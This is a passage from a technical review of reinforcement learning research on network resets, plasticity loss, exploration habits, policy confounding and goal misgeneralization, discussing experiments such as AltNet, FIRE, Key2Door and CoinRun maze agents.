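Nikishin and colleagues then varied the procedure, mostly with DrQ. When they emptied the replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Resets can therefore work despite looking wasteful because the agent keeps its buffer. In cheetah-run, an agent with its buffer intact regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps.

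In another test, each reset restored the layers' initial weights instead of drawing new random ones, and the agent did almost as well. The same weights led to good performance once the agent had more data to train on, so unlucky initial weights were not the problem.

Resetting only the optimizer made almost no difference. Adam's two running averages fade within about 10 and 1,000 updates, so they are unlikely to retain the effects of early experience for long.

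The best number of layers to reset varied. Resetting SPR's whole network clearly hurt it, while DrQ did slightly better with three layers reset than with one. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that good features are harder to relearn in Atari than in the control tasks. Resetting a random half of the weights was no better than resetting the last layers, and sometimes worse. When only one network was reset, resetting the critic worked best.

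The first reset brought most of the improvement, but in some tasks the agent needed more, and Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten per run. Standard protections against overfitting did not replace resets. A penalty on large weights lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered it to 219.

### Damage that a reset undoes

Resets can rescue an agent whose value estimates have diverged. In walker-stand, DrQ's estimates became far too high, and hundreds of thousands of steps of ordinary training did not correct them. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. This fits the evidence that value divergence causes many failures at high replay ratios. A full reset removes any fault that lies in the weights, whereas feature normalization and learning-rate re-warming target particular faults.

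Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested resets on SAC agents with noise added to their observations or actions, using three tasks and five runs per setting. Random noise should average out over a long run, but only if the agent gives early and late samples similar weight. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, but not on walker-run. Averaged over the tasks, their advantage grew with observation noise but not with action noise. On humanoid-walk, the advantage disappeared at the highest level of observation noise.

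Resets combined with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise tested, but did better under action noise.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured plasticity directly by training the critic to fit its own current outputs plus random offsets, then recording the share of the initial error removed after a fixed number of updates. In the two harder tasks with strong observation noise, plasticity fell most at the start of training, and the fall after each reset was smaller than the one before. A growing buffer could explain this, because each new network starts with more varied data than the last.

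Resets seem to undo some damage that builds up later in training, as well as harm from the first few thousand transitions. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) stopped resetting their agents after 400,000 steps of quadruped-run, when the buffer was already large, and performance then declined.

### What a new network sees in an old buffer

Uniform sampling from a growing buffer favours old transitions. In a run of a million steps with one draw per step, the earlier formula gives about ln(1,000,000/1,000) = 6.9 draws for transition 1,000 and 0.7 for transition 500,000. Kang and colleagues point out that resets do not correct this imbalance, because they do not change how the agent samples its buffer.

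After a full reset, the totals for the whole run overstate the influence of early data, because the draws made before the reset shaped weights that no longer exist. If the last reset comes at step 800,000, each transition stored before then is drawn an average of about ln(1,000,000/800,000) = 0.22 times to train the new network by the end of the run, regardless of its age. If the agent resets only its last layers, the earlier layers still carry the effects of all 6.9 draws of a transition stored at step 1,000.

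After a full reset, the remaining imbalance is that the newest data is drawn less often than everything else. Transition 900,000 gets 0.11 draws, half as many as older transitions. Most of each batch also comes from earlier policies, because they filled most of the buffer.

Kang and colleagues' algorithm, Forget-and-Grow, changes the sampling itself. At step t, it gives transition i the weight

w = max(τ, (1 − ε)^(t − i)),

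and draws transitions in proportion to their weights. The weight of a transition shrinks by a fraction ε at each step until it reaches the floor τ. Without the floor, the expected number of draws for any transition would stay below β/ε, where β is the number of draws per step, no matter how long the run. But old transitions would then virtually disappear from training, which Kang and colleagues found could hurt the agent. With the floor, the guarantee no longer holds, because an old transition always keeps some chance of another draw.

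Their main experiments use ε = 0.00001 and τ = 0.1, so a transition's weight takes about 230,000 steps to reach the floor. The table shows how this changes the expected number of draws by step 1,000,000, again with one draw per step.

| Transition | Uniform, whole run | Uniform, after reset at 800,000 | Decay, whole run | Decay, after reset at 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.22 | 5.2 | 0.13 |
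| 500,000 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 900,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Decay has little effect on the total number of draws for transition 1,000, because most of them happen while the buffer is still small. It matters more after a reset, when the new network trains on transition 900,000 three times as often as on the older transitions.

Kang and colleagues tested whether resets alone were enough by measuring the critic's error across the whole buffer every 100,000 steps. On humanoid-walk, resets greatly reduced the error, but the error on the newest transitions still rose as training went on. They interpreted this as a remaining primacy bias. This evidence is fairly weak, because the critic has trained least on the newest transitions and would probably fit them worse even if early data had done no lasting harm.

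The improvements in performance are more persuasive, although several changes contributed to them. A version of SAC that combined resets with replay decay and a growing critic scored 53% higher on humanoid-walk and 27% higher on HalfCheetah than SAC with resets alone. In a separate comparison on four tasks, with three runs each, decay beat prioritized replay, which favours transitions with large errors, and both beat uniform sampling. The full algorithm did well on most of 41 tasks, but it needs more computation and longer training. It still uses resets, seven per run in most tasks, with the first at step 15,000.

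Old data can still help the agent. Emptying the buffer was harmful, and Maheshwari and colleagues' agents did worse with a buffer of 400,000 transitions than with one of a million.

### Keeping a trained agent in control

The drop in performance after each reset may be harmless in a simulator, but it could be dangerous for a real robot. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) suggests that resets can also cause permanent losses by disrupting useful structure in the weights. Several newer methods are designed to keep more of what the agent has learned.

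AltNet trains two networks on a shared replay buffer, but only one acts at a time. At each reset, the acting network gets new weights and becomes passive, and the other, already trained network takes over, so a freshly reset network never controls the agent.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared the methods by average reward over all of training, which reflects the drops in performance as well as the final level. In cheetah-run at one update per step, ordinary resets lowered this average from 616 to 530, while AltNet raised it to 658. Over four tasks, AltNet averaged 543, compared with 467 for ordinary resets and 430 for SAC without resets. The second network adds computation to training, but a smaller version of AltNet with the same total number of parameters as a single agent did about as well. Using four networks did not improve the results further.

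AltNet succeeds even though Ostrovski and colleagues found that passive agents usually failed. This might be because its passive network trains on a large buffer that several earlier networks helped to fill, and because SAC's policy is deliberately random, so the data include more alternatives to the preferred action. Once the passive network takes over, it can also correct its remaining errors by acting on them and learning from the results.

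AltNet can also work without a replay buffer. Maheshwari and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million steps to make a simulated ant walk. Performance collapsed after ordinary resets because the new network had no stored experience to relearn from. With AltNet, the passive network learned from the active network's current experience, and the agent earned nearly twice as much reward as ordinary PPO.

### Changing the weights less

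Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, adjust the old weights instead of replacing them. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure how much. FIRE moves each matrix W to

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

which is the closest matrix whose singular values all equal 1. The directions stay the same, but none of them dominates any longer.

Computing this exactly would be slow for a large network, so FIRE repeats an update that changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Five rounds were enough in practice, and the method adds less than 1% to training time. Under simplifying assumptions, Han and colleagues prove that weights near this form limit the number of dormant units, the loss of feature rank and the curvature of the training loss.

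Han and colleagues tested FIRE on three Atari games and three humanoid tasks, applying it once, halfway through training. Every method started from the same checkpoint and buffer, so earlier luck could not favour one of them. FIRE did better than a full reset in Asterix and about as well in the other two Atari games. The comparison assumes that the agent still has its past data. Having that data may not be enough to make a full reset worthwhile everywhere, since in their language-model test a full reset was worse than doing nothing.

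A different approach is to change only the units that seem to contribute least. Some earlier methods replace all the weights of such a unit at once, which can destabilize training. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, instead move a unit's incoming weights part of the way to new random values:

w ← (1 − r)w + r · w_new.

The method also multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by 1 − r. The value of r depends on the unit's utility, which is the average size of the gradient it receives, relative to its layer. Units with average or below-average utility get the maximum r. At 10% above average utility, r is about a third of the maximum, and at 20% above, it is about 8%.

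McCutcheon and colleagues trained PPO on a version of Slippery Ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when reward fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. Partial resets had no collapses in 15 runs, and every other method had some. The result depends somewhat on the threshold for the fall in reward. Partial resets were still the only method without a collapse at 4,000, but at 10,000, two of the methods that replace whole units also had none. McCutcheon and colleagues object that the 10,000 threshold leaves out agents that never reach such a high peak.

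This experiment tests whether an agent can keep adapting to a changing task, so it does not show that partial resets would undo early overfitting on a fixed task. Stronger resets also preserve more plasticity but can reduce the agent's peak performance.

### Resetting the part that explores

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) uses resets to help an agent collect new data. Its algorithm, DEVOTE, has one policy that pursues reward and another that also seeks unfamiliar situations. The second policy chooses all the actions during training. What counts as unfamiliar changes as the agent explores, so this policy must keep adapting even when the task stays the same.

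At fixed intervals, DEVOTE applies a soft reset only to the exploring policy and the network that predicts future novelty, moving their weights part of the way towards new random values. It does not reset the critic that estimates task reward.

In a U-shaped maze without rewards, agents with stronger soft resets visited more of the maze. Without resets, the share of dormant units grew and exploration eventually stalled. Removing the resets also made DEVOTE perform much worse in a spiral maze, where the unexplored area keeps moving further along the path. Removing them mattered less for a simulated cheetah, where producing a useful novelty signal was the harder problem.

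Here, exploration lock-in came partly from a network that had stopped learning. The soft resets kept the agent able to follow a signal towards the missing data, but did not supply the data themselves. An ordinary reset includes no such signal.

### Would a reset change the proxy goal?

Apparently no published experiment has reset an agent's network and then checked whether the agent pursues a different proxy goal. The studies above measured reward, plasticity or how much of an environment the agent explored, none of which shows what goal an agent pursues. Knowing what a reset keeps still allows some predictions.

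If the maze agent that always heads for the top right corner learned from a replay buffer, and the yellow line was in that corner in every training maze, a new network would face the same ambiguity as the old one. It might settle on a different rule, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents sometimes did with a new seed, but nothing in the data would favour the intended goal.

A reset is more likely to help if the buffer already contains lines in other places and the old network failed to learn from them. This resembles the original buffer experiment, but here the old network failed to learn about the line's location. The number of such transitions in the buffer would still matter, because the new network would also lose little reward by ignoring a rare exception.

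If the agent never reached a line outside the corner, the reset could help only by changing what the agent does next. A newly reset agent acts almost at random and might reach such a line by chance, but it would not have long to do so. Recovery took a few thousand steps in cheetah-run, and 5,000 steps would cover only ten full-length maze episodes. Meanwhile, the agent would be relearning from a buffer full of successful trips to the corner. AltNet would remove this brief period of random behaviour, because its new network does not act until it has trained.

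Resetting only the last layer is less likely to work if the earlier layers represent position well and shape poorly. Position would still be easier for the new layer to use, as it was for the old one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of an image classifier was responsible for its reliance on misleading features. Earlier layers usually did more to encode the misleading features, while later layers did more to lose the useful features. If the same holds for agents, a last-layer reset would leave in place much of the encoding that a proxy depends on. FIRE and partial resets might leave even more, since they are designed to preserve what the network has learned.

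The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained maze agents with PPO to reach an object of one colour and shape, then to reach another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. Agents still favoured features of the first object after 3 million steps of training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features.

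PPO keeps no replay buffer, so fully resetting these agents between stages would have produced agents trained only on the second object. The reset would have erased their inherited preference and everything they had learned about mazes. But an off-policy agent's replay buffer would still contain rewards for reaching the first object, and a new network could relearn the preference from them.

When the training levels are ambiguous, changing them is a more direct remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen levels with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that pursues a proxy for the goal falls short on levels where the two differ, so these methods train it on more of those levels. They made goal misgeneralization less common but did not always find the policy the theory recommends.

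Researchers could test resets directly and fairly easily by training off-policy agents in mazes where the line is usually in the corner. Halfway through training, they would copy each agent and reset the network of one copy, while both copies keep the replay buffer. After further training, they would move the line elsewhere and test whether each copy goes to the corner or the line. Repeating the reset with several new sets of weights for each buffer would show how much of that preference comes from the stored data and how much from the random initial weights.

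## How can an agent's habits hide the difference between a goal and its proxy?

Replacing an agent's network cannot help if its data fit the goal and its proxy equally well. Sometimes the training levels alone make the data ambiguous. But the agent's actions also determine which parts of each level it sees, so it can collect ambiguous data even in an environment where other data could have distinguished the goal from the proxy.

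### What behaviour can settle

Suppose again that the designer wants the maze agent to reach the yellow line, and that the proxy is reaching the top right corner. Let q be the chance that an episode produces evidence that distinguishes the goal from the proxy. The key question is how q depends on the policy.

If every training maze has a single line, always in the corner, q is zero under every policy, and exploration cannot help.

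Now suppose every maze has a line in the corner, and half of them also have a second line down a side passage. An agent that always heads for the corner earns its 10 points every time and never encounters evidence against the habit. Its q is zero, while q could be close to one half for an agent that searches the side passages.

Finally, suppose each maze has one line, and in half of the mazes it lies outside the corner. Going to the corner now fails half the time, while going to the line always works, so an agent that reaches either place collects evidence. (A failed trip shows only that the corner does not always pay. It does not show what to do instead, so an agent can still get stuck there.)

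Self-reinforcing exploration matters most in the mazes with an optional second line. An early preference for the corner lowers q, and a low q makes that preference less likely to change. As with the hot stove effect, early results determine how much more evidence the agent gets.

### Counting informative episodes

Say that 5% of episodes separate the goal from the proxy (the numbers are invented). If the agent's behaviour cannot change that share, 10,000 episodes contain about 500 informative ones. If the share instead halves every 1,000 episodes as a habit sets in, the expected total after n episodes is

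0.05 × (1,000 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−n/1,000)),

which comes to about 72 after 10,000 episodes.

| Episodes so far | Informative, constant share | Informative, growing habit | Share of all episodes, growing habit | Current share, growing habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 36 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 54 | 2.7% | 1.25% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 70 | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 72 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

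Half of the 72 arrive in the first 1,000 episodes, and the last 1,000 contribute about 0.07. Training for longer would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 73. An off-policy agent that keeps all its experience still has the early evidence in its buffer, but an on-policy agent learns only from its current episodes, which are almost never informative by the end.

The share of distinguishing levels may matter more than their number. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share in three grid worlds, drawing levels at random so that the agent could not affect the mix. Goal misgeneralization persisted until the share reached about 10% in two of the environments and about 1% in the third. There, much longer training made agents only slightly more robust, although it gave them many more distinguishing levels. Where the threshold is about 10%, even a constant share of 5% might not be enough.

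### A route that replaces a memory

An agent's behaviour can also create a misleading correlation between observations and reward, one that the environment does not contain. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding.

One of their environments is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to walk to the far end and choose the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one and -0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to use its record of past observations to know which goal is correct.

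Suppose the agent gets into the habit of taking the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Being on the upper route now suggests that the signal was green. If the agent follows the habit with probability h, and the signals are equally common, a fraction h of its trips along the upper route follow a green signal. An agent that ignored the signal there and always chose the green goal would earn

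h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1

on average, leaving aside the cost of steps. An agent that used the signal would earn 1. Ignoring it therefore costs 1 point when h is 0.5, 0.2 when h is 0.9, and 0.02 when h is 0.99. Once the habit is perfect, ignoring the signal costs nothing, and reward no longer gives the network any reason to keep using it.

The formal definition compares what the agent sees with what it would see if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the network uses, such as location. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

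R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in predictions of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy actually visits. The "do" on the right means placing the agent at that location regardless of how it would normally get there. At the green goal, the habitual agent always receives 1. An agent placed there could receive either 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

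To test for the habit, the researchers added ice that made the agent slide from one route to the other. PPO agents at first improved in both versions of the maze. As they settled on fixed routes, their scores fell on the ice but stayed high in the ordinary maze. A test that changed only the recorded signal confirmed that the trained policies were ignoring it.

These agents had collected the corrective data early in training and learned from them, but narrower experience later undid that learning. This order is the reverse of the primacy bias. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek suggest that policy confounding could also help cause the primacy bias if an agent's random early behaviour creates misleading correlations of its own, but they did not test this.

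Older data can preserve the distinction. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 transitions still chose correctly on the ice, but agents with a buffer of 10,000 got worse. Agents with the smaller buffer also chose correctly if they kept taking random actions 10% of the time instead of stopping exploration. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-Maze.

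The same amount of randomness was not enough in Key2Door, an environment where the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. The agent learns to treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key. Training would reveal this mistake only if the agent walked most of the corridor without picking up the key, which rarely happens when it takes only occasional random steps.

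### Making rare mistakes count

Some updates give rare events more influence. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied the effect of subtracting a value baseline, which earlier helped agents avoid settling on a worse option. The result, called the advantage, is the return that follows an action minus the average return the network predicts across situations it does not distinguish from the current one.

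Let P be the probability of a particular situation and action, given only what the network represents. Let Q be the return that follows, and Q̃ the average return over all the other situations and actions that share this representation. The baseline is then V = PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, so the advantage is

A = Q − V = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

The more common a combination is, the smaller the factor 1 − P, and the less each example of it changes the network.

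Suau illustrated this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Consider a policy that takes the best action 80% of the time and a network that uses only location. In the last cell before the door, the agent has the key on 99.7% of visits. Moving towards the door has these values:

| | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.015 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.985 |

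If the update uses raw returns, every successful trip strongly reinforces moving towards the door. Moving towards the door without the key changes nothing, because the return is zero. If the update uses advantages, successful trips have little effect and rare mistakes have a large one.

With unlimited data, updates based on raw returns and updates based on advantages would have the same average. But a batch with 100 visits to the last cell has only about a 26% chance of including at least one without the key. If it includes none, raw returns keep pushing the network towards a rule based on location alone, while advantages leave it almost unchanged.

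Suau trained PPO and another policy gradient method, REINFORCE, in three grid worlds, with ten seeds each. Agents trained on advantages did well on their usual routes and when forced off them, while agents trained on raw returns did well only on their usual routes. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw returns in Key2Door and one other environment, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

PPO failed in *Bad Habits* even though it normally uses advantages already, because most implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contains only successful trips, its small advantages become large again. When Suau trained PPO in Key2Door with this rescaling, it again did badly off its usual route.

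The proof assumes that returns come at least partly from real episodes. If a network estimates them entirely from the same limited representation, the result no longer holds in this form. The advantage slows the loss of a distinction the network has already learned, but an agent that never reaches the door without the key still has no mistake to learn from.

### When the evidence is already there

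Causal confusion means relying on something that merely accompanies reward as if it caused the reward. Researchers first studied it mainly in agents that imitate recorded behaviour. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that many reinforcement learning algorithms also become confused when they explore too little, even though an agent that acts for itself might be expected to discover such errors.

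Some of those algorithms come with PAC-MDP guarantees that, with high probability, the agent will act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. These guarantees concern reward in the training environment, so an agent can satisfy them while relying on a proxy that earns as much reward there as the goal. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues report that this causal confusion can cause catastrophic failures after even mild changes to the environment. Their exploration strategy, which lets the agent test causal hypotheses by acting, avoided the confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

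In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) adapted a traffic environment from that work to test what happens when the agent does not have to collect the evidence itself. The agent follows other vehicles towards a traffic light. A tile in the corner of the image turns yellow whenever the vehicle ahead stops, so stopping only when the tile is yellow is usually right, but it is wrong when the agent is first in the queue at a red light. In a fixed dataset of 7,000 episodes, following the tile gave the best action in 98% of the data points.

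Agents trained on uniformly drawn examples eventually learned to obey the light, but they needed four times as many updates as agents that never saw the tile. Choosing more examples where several value networks disagreed, or where the prediction error was large, removed most of this delay. So in this environment, 2% was enough once the evidence was in the dataset and the agents had trained for long enough.

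One maze dataset had 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with the goal placed at random. On this dataset, selective sampling reached uniform sampling's best score in half as many updates, though the two ended up at similar scores. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, selective sampling from 70% of the data beat uniform sampling from all of it. If the network is not learning from the rare examples it already has, then collecting more of the same skewed data would be a poor fix.

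Selective sampling can give 72 informative episodes more weight, but it cannot select episodes that an online agent with a strong habit never generated.

### Exploration that tests an explanation

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) rewarded an agent for finding errors in a causal model of its environment. In their grid world, the agent's health falls at every step and rises when it eats food. Keys open chests, which give reward. In some layouts, the agent nearly always has a key by the time it reaches the food. The model, which is separate from the agent and trained to predict what happens next, then wrongly represents having a key as a cause of better health.

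The model continues to treat the key as a cause of better health partly because the food cue is unreliable. Cells sometimes appear to contain food when they don't, so "food and a key" predicts better health more accurately than "food" does. The agent has to spend its key on a chest and then eat to expose the error. Neither a random policy nor a policy trained on the ordinary reward did this often enough, and the model very rarely identified the correct causes.

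The researchers tried three kinds of reward for testing the model:

- Under the *edge* method, the agent earns reward for making a supposed cause high while its supposed effect stays low, such as holding a key while in poor health.
- Under the *node* method, it earns reward for setting one chosen variable to a particular value.
- Under the *loss* method, it earns reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

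All three methods found the correct causes more often than ordinary training did. The loss method worked best in the layout where the researchers compared them, because the other two must first pick the right link or variable to test.

A second example in the same paper shows when a predictor will rely on a misleading cue. The agent can earn a reward at the end of a short path or a long one. One cue marks both rewards but fails to appear with probability p. The other, misleading cue always marks the reward on the short path but never the one on the long path. If a fraction q of rewarded episodes end on the long path, relying on the first cue gives an error rate of p, and relying on the second gives q. A predictor that can use only one cue will therefore rely on the misleading one whenever q < p. Random exploration rarely completes a long path, so q is often small.

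The same condition applies to the table of informative episodes. Suppose the cue for the intended goal fails 1% of the time. With a growing habit, a predictor trained on current episodes would switch to the proxy after about 2,300 episodes, when fewer than 1% of episodes are informative. A predictor trained equally on every episode so far would also switch, but only after about 7,200.

Exploration can also help without testing any particular explanation. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses four cross-shaped levels, each with its own background colour and starting arm, in which the agent has to reach the centre. If the agent always goes straight there, it sees each colour with only one direction of movement, so it can learn to steer by colour. If it visits the other arms first, it moves in every direction under every colour,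 which removes the correlation.

The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, then lets the ordinary agent continue from wherever that period ends. It also works for on-policy agents. The agent benefits both from visiting additional situations and from learning accurately in them. In a task with four connected rooms, adding random transitions to DQN's buffer slightly improved performance in new levels but made its value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go improved performance more and kept the estimates accurate. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* (2024), reports gains in some environments but not others, possibly because the exploration period did not always take the agent anywhere new.

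Another way to search for evidence against a proxy is to choose levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. But the agent's habits can mislead this search too. The practical version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested uses the agent's best score so far in a level as its estimate of the best possible reward. If the agent has never done well in a level, its shortfall looks small, and the method passes over that level.

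This happened in a task where the agent collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good proxy for the goal. In the distinguishing levels, chests were scarce and the agent rarely did well by chance. One of the level-selection methods did worse than choosing levels at random. When the researchers instead gave that method the true best score for each level, it was robust in all three environments, even when only one in 100,000 original levels was a distinguishing level.

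### Failures off the usual path

Most of this evidence comes from small grid worlds that researchers built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. There is broader evidence that agents fail when they leave their usual paths, but those failures do not always involve a proxy goal.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested trained agents by starting them from the middle of other agents' successful runs. In a task with a simulated humanoid, PPO agents failed 3.9% of ordinary tests, but they failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. For SAC, the figures were 0.9% and 38.0%. The agents had learned to balance in different postures, and often could not recover when started in another agent's posture. A simulated four-legged robot was much easier to take over, with PPO agents failing from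 only 3.5% of such states.

Lan and colleagues reduced SAC's failures more than threefold in most settings by starting some training episodes from situations the agent had visited earlier. This broadened its experience without requiring another agent. But the humanoids failed by falling over, which shows that they lacked skill outside their usual postures rather than that they had a goal misgeneralization problem.

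In the T-Maze, an agent that had slid on the ice could still walk to a goal but no longer chose the right one. It may have been pursuing "the goal on this side", or it may only have stopped using the information it needed. Key2Door is a clearer case of an agent pursuing a proxy. The intended goal is to open the door with the key, but during training, just heading for the door from the last cell works almost every time. When placed in that cell without the key, the agent goes straight to the door and earns nothing.

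## Does chance early experience decide which proxy goal is learned?

The layout of Key2Door pushed agents towards one proxy. Other environments offer several proxies that earn the same reward, so an agent could learn any of them. In some experiments nearly every run learned the same one, while in others the choice depended on the random seed. No experiment has yet traced the seed's effect to what the agent did early in training.

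### The same proxy in every run

In the platform game CoinRun, agents learned to run right and ignore the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained them on 100,000 levels where the obstacles varied but the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins less often than that, so the coin probably still attracted them a little. Placing 2% of the coins randomly greatly reduced the problem. This was the smallest nonzero share they tested, and larger shares reduced the problem further.

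Langosco and colleagues report consistent results across seeds. Agents ran right in CoinRun, went to the corner in one maze and to the yellow object in another, and hoarded keys in a game that rewarded only opening chests. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal, or that come up more often. In the chest game, for example, picking up a key nearly always led to reward, because chests outnumbered keys two to one.

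A single CoinRun agent learned two different proxies from the same experience. Its actor learned to move right, while its critic learned to value the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times, although the critic rated the far side lower. The actor and critic shared image-processing layers and trained on the same episodes, so the difference must come from how each of them learns.

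### Changing only the seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated why maze agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They first found a weakness in the original test. Shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear in about half of the levels, while the gem disappeared in only about a fifth. Some agents may have gone to the gem because they could not see the line.

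The researchers therefore built simpler mazes. Every maze was five squares by five, the objects had pure colours, and there were no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. This cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent, and they trained over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed.

The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and recorded which of two objects it reached first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it. With 1,000 levels, the sampling error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain large differences between agents. They also checked that agents could still navigate. A trained agent reached an object in about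 4 steps, compared with 96 for one acting at random.

In the first experiment, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that much of the apparent split between agents that learned shape and agents that learned colour could be explained more simply by which colour channel each agent relied on. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that relies on red cannot easily detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while an agent that relies on green can detect both objects and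 may choose the line.

The patterned backgrounds in these mazes contained unequal amounts of each colour, which could have made one colour channel more useful. The researchers therefore trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Channel choice therefore explains much of the agents' behavior, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned to prefer the line shape.

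Another result does not fit the channel explanation at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a pure red line against black, visible only in the red channel. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line, which has the right shape, and a red gem, which has the right colour. Both are equally bright in the red channel, yet the agents again split roughly evenly. The researchers could not explain this.

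To look for rarer outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. They also searched many measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some odd agents. The experiment shows that such agents exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

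### What the seed might have changed

The seed set both the initial weights and the training levels. A difference in either soon changes the agent's actions and experience. The red channel could have gained a small lead by chance. For example, the initial weights might have responded more strongly to red, or the first few levels might have had backgrounds against which red stood out. Further training could then have enlarged that lead.

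Every yellow line was equally red and green, so no route through the maze would have shown the agent that one channel was the wrong one to use. This rules out exploration lock-in, in which the agent's own behaviour keeps it from finding such evidence. Early experience may still have influenced which channel the agent learned to use, but this study cannot separate that influence from the effect of the initial weights.

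A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of experience from that of the initial weights. Researchers would train one group of agents from the same initial weights on different levels, and another from different weights on the same levels, then see which group had more similar preferences. A similar experiment has been done for reward, but not for goals.

### When luck enters a training run

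In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied why identical agents can earn very different rewards. They trained DrQ-v2 agents on the five simulated control tasks where the algorithm's results varied most. On a walking task, several of 40 runs learned almost nothing in the first 500 episodes, and most of those never recovered.

To test whether these runs had started badly, the researchers trained agents in pairs. Both agents in a pair started with the same weights and the same experience from random actions. Everything after that varied independently, including the agents' actions, the environment's randomness and the training batches.

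If a run's score is the sum of a part due to the shared start and an independent part due to later events, the correlation between paired scores is

ρ = Var(start) / (Var(start) + Var(later)).

A correlation of 1 would mean that the start decided everything, and 0 that it decided nothing. The measured correlations were close to zero on all five tasks, but each task had only ten pairs. If the true correlation were zero, an estimate from ten pairs would typically be off by about 0.3 at any one point in training. Averaging over time and tasks reduces this error, but the experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The results do make it unlikely that good and bad starts explain most of the variation.

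In the failed runs, the agents' actions also stayed stuck at the ends of their range. The network squashes each action into the range from −1 to 1, and when its raw output is very large, the action sits at one end and the gradient almost vanishes. All the runs inspected began this way, but most escaped. The failed agents still had data to learn from, because they received some reward and the algorithm varied their actions by adding exploration noise after the squashing. But with almost no gradient, they could hardly update their policies.

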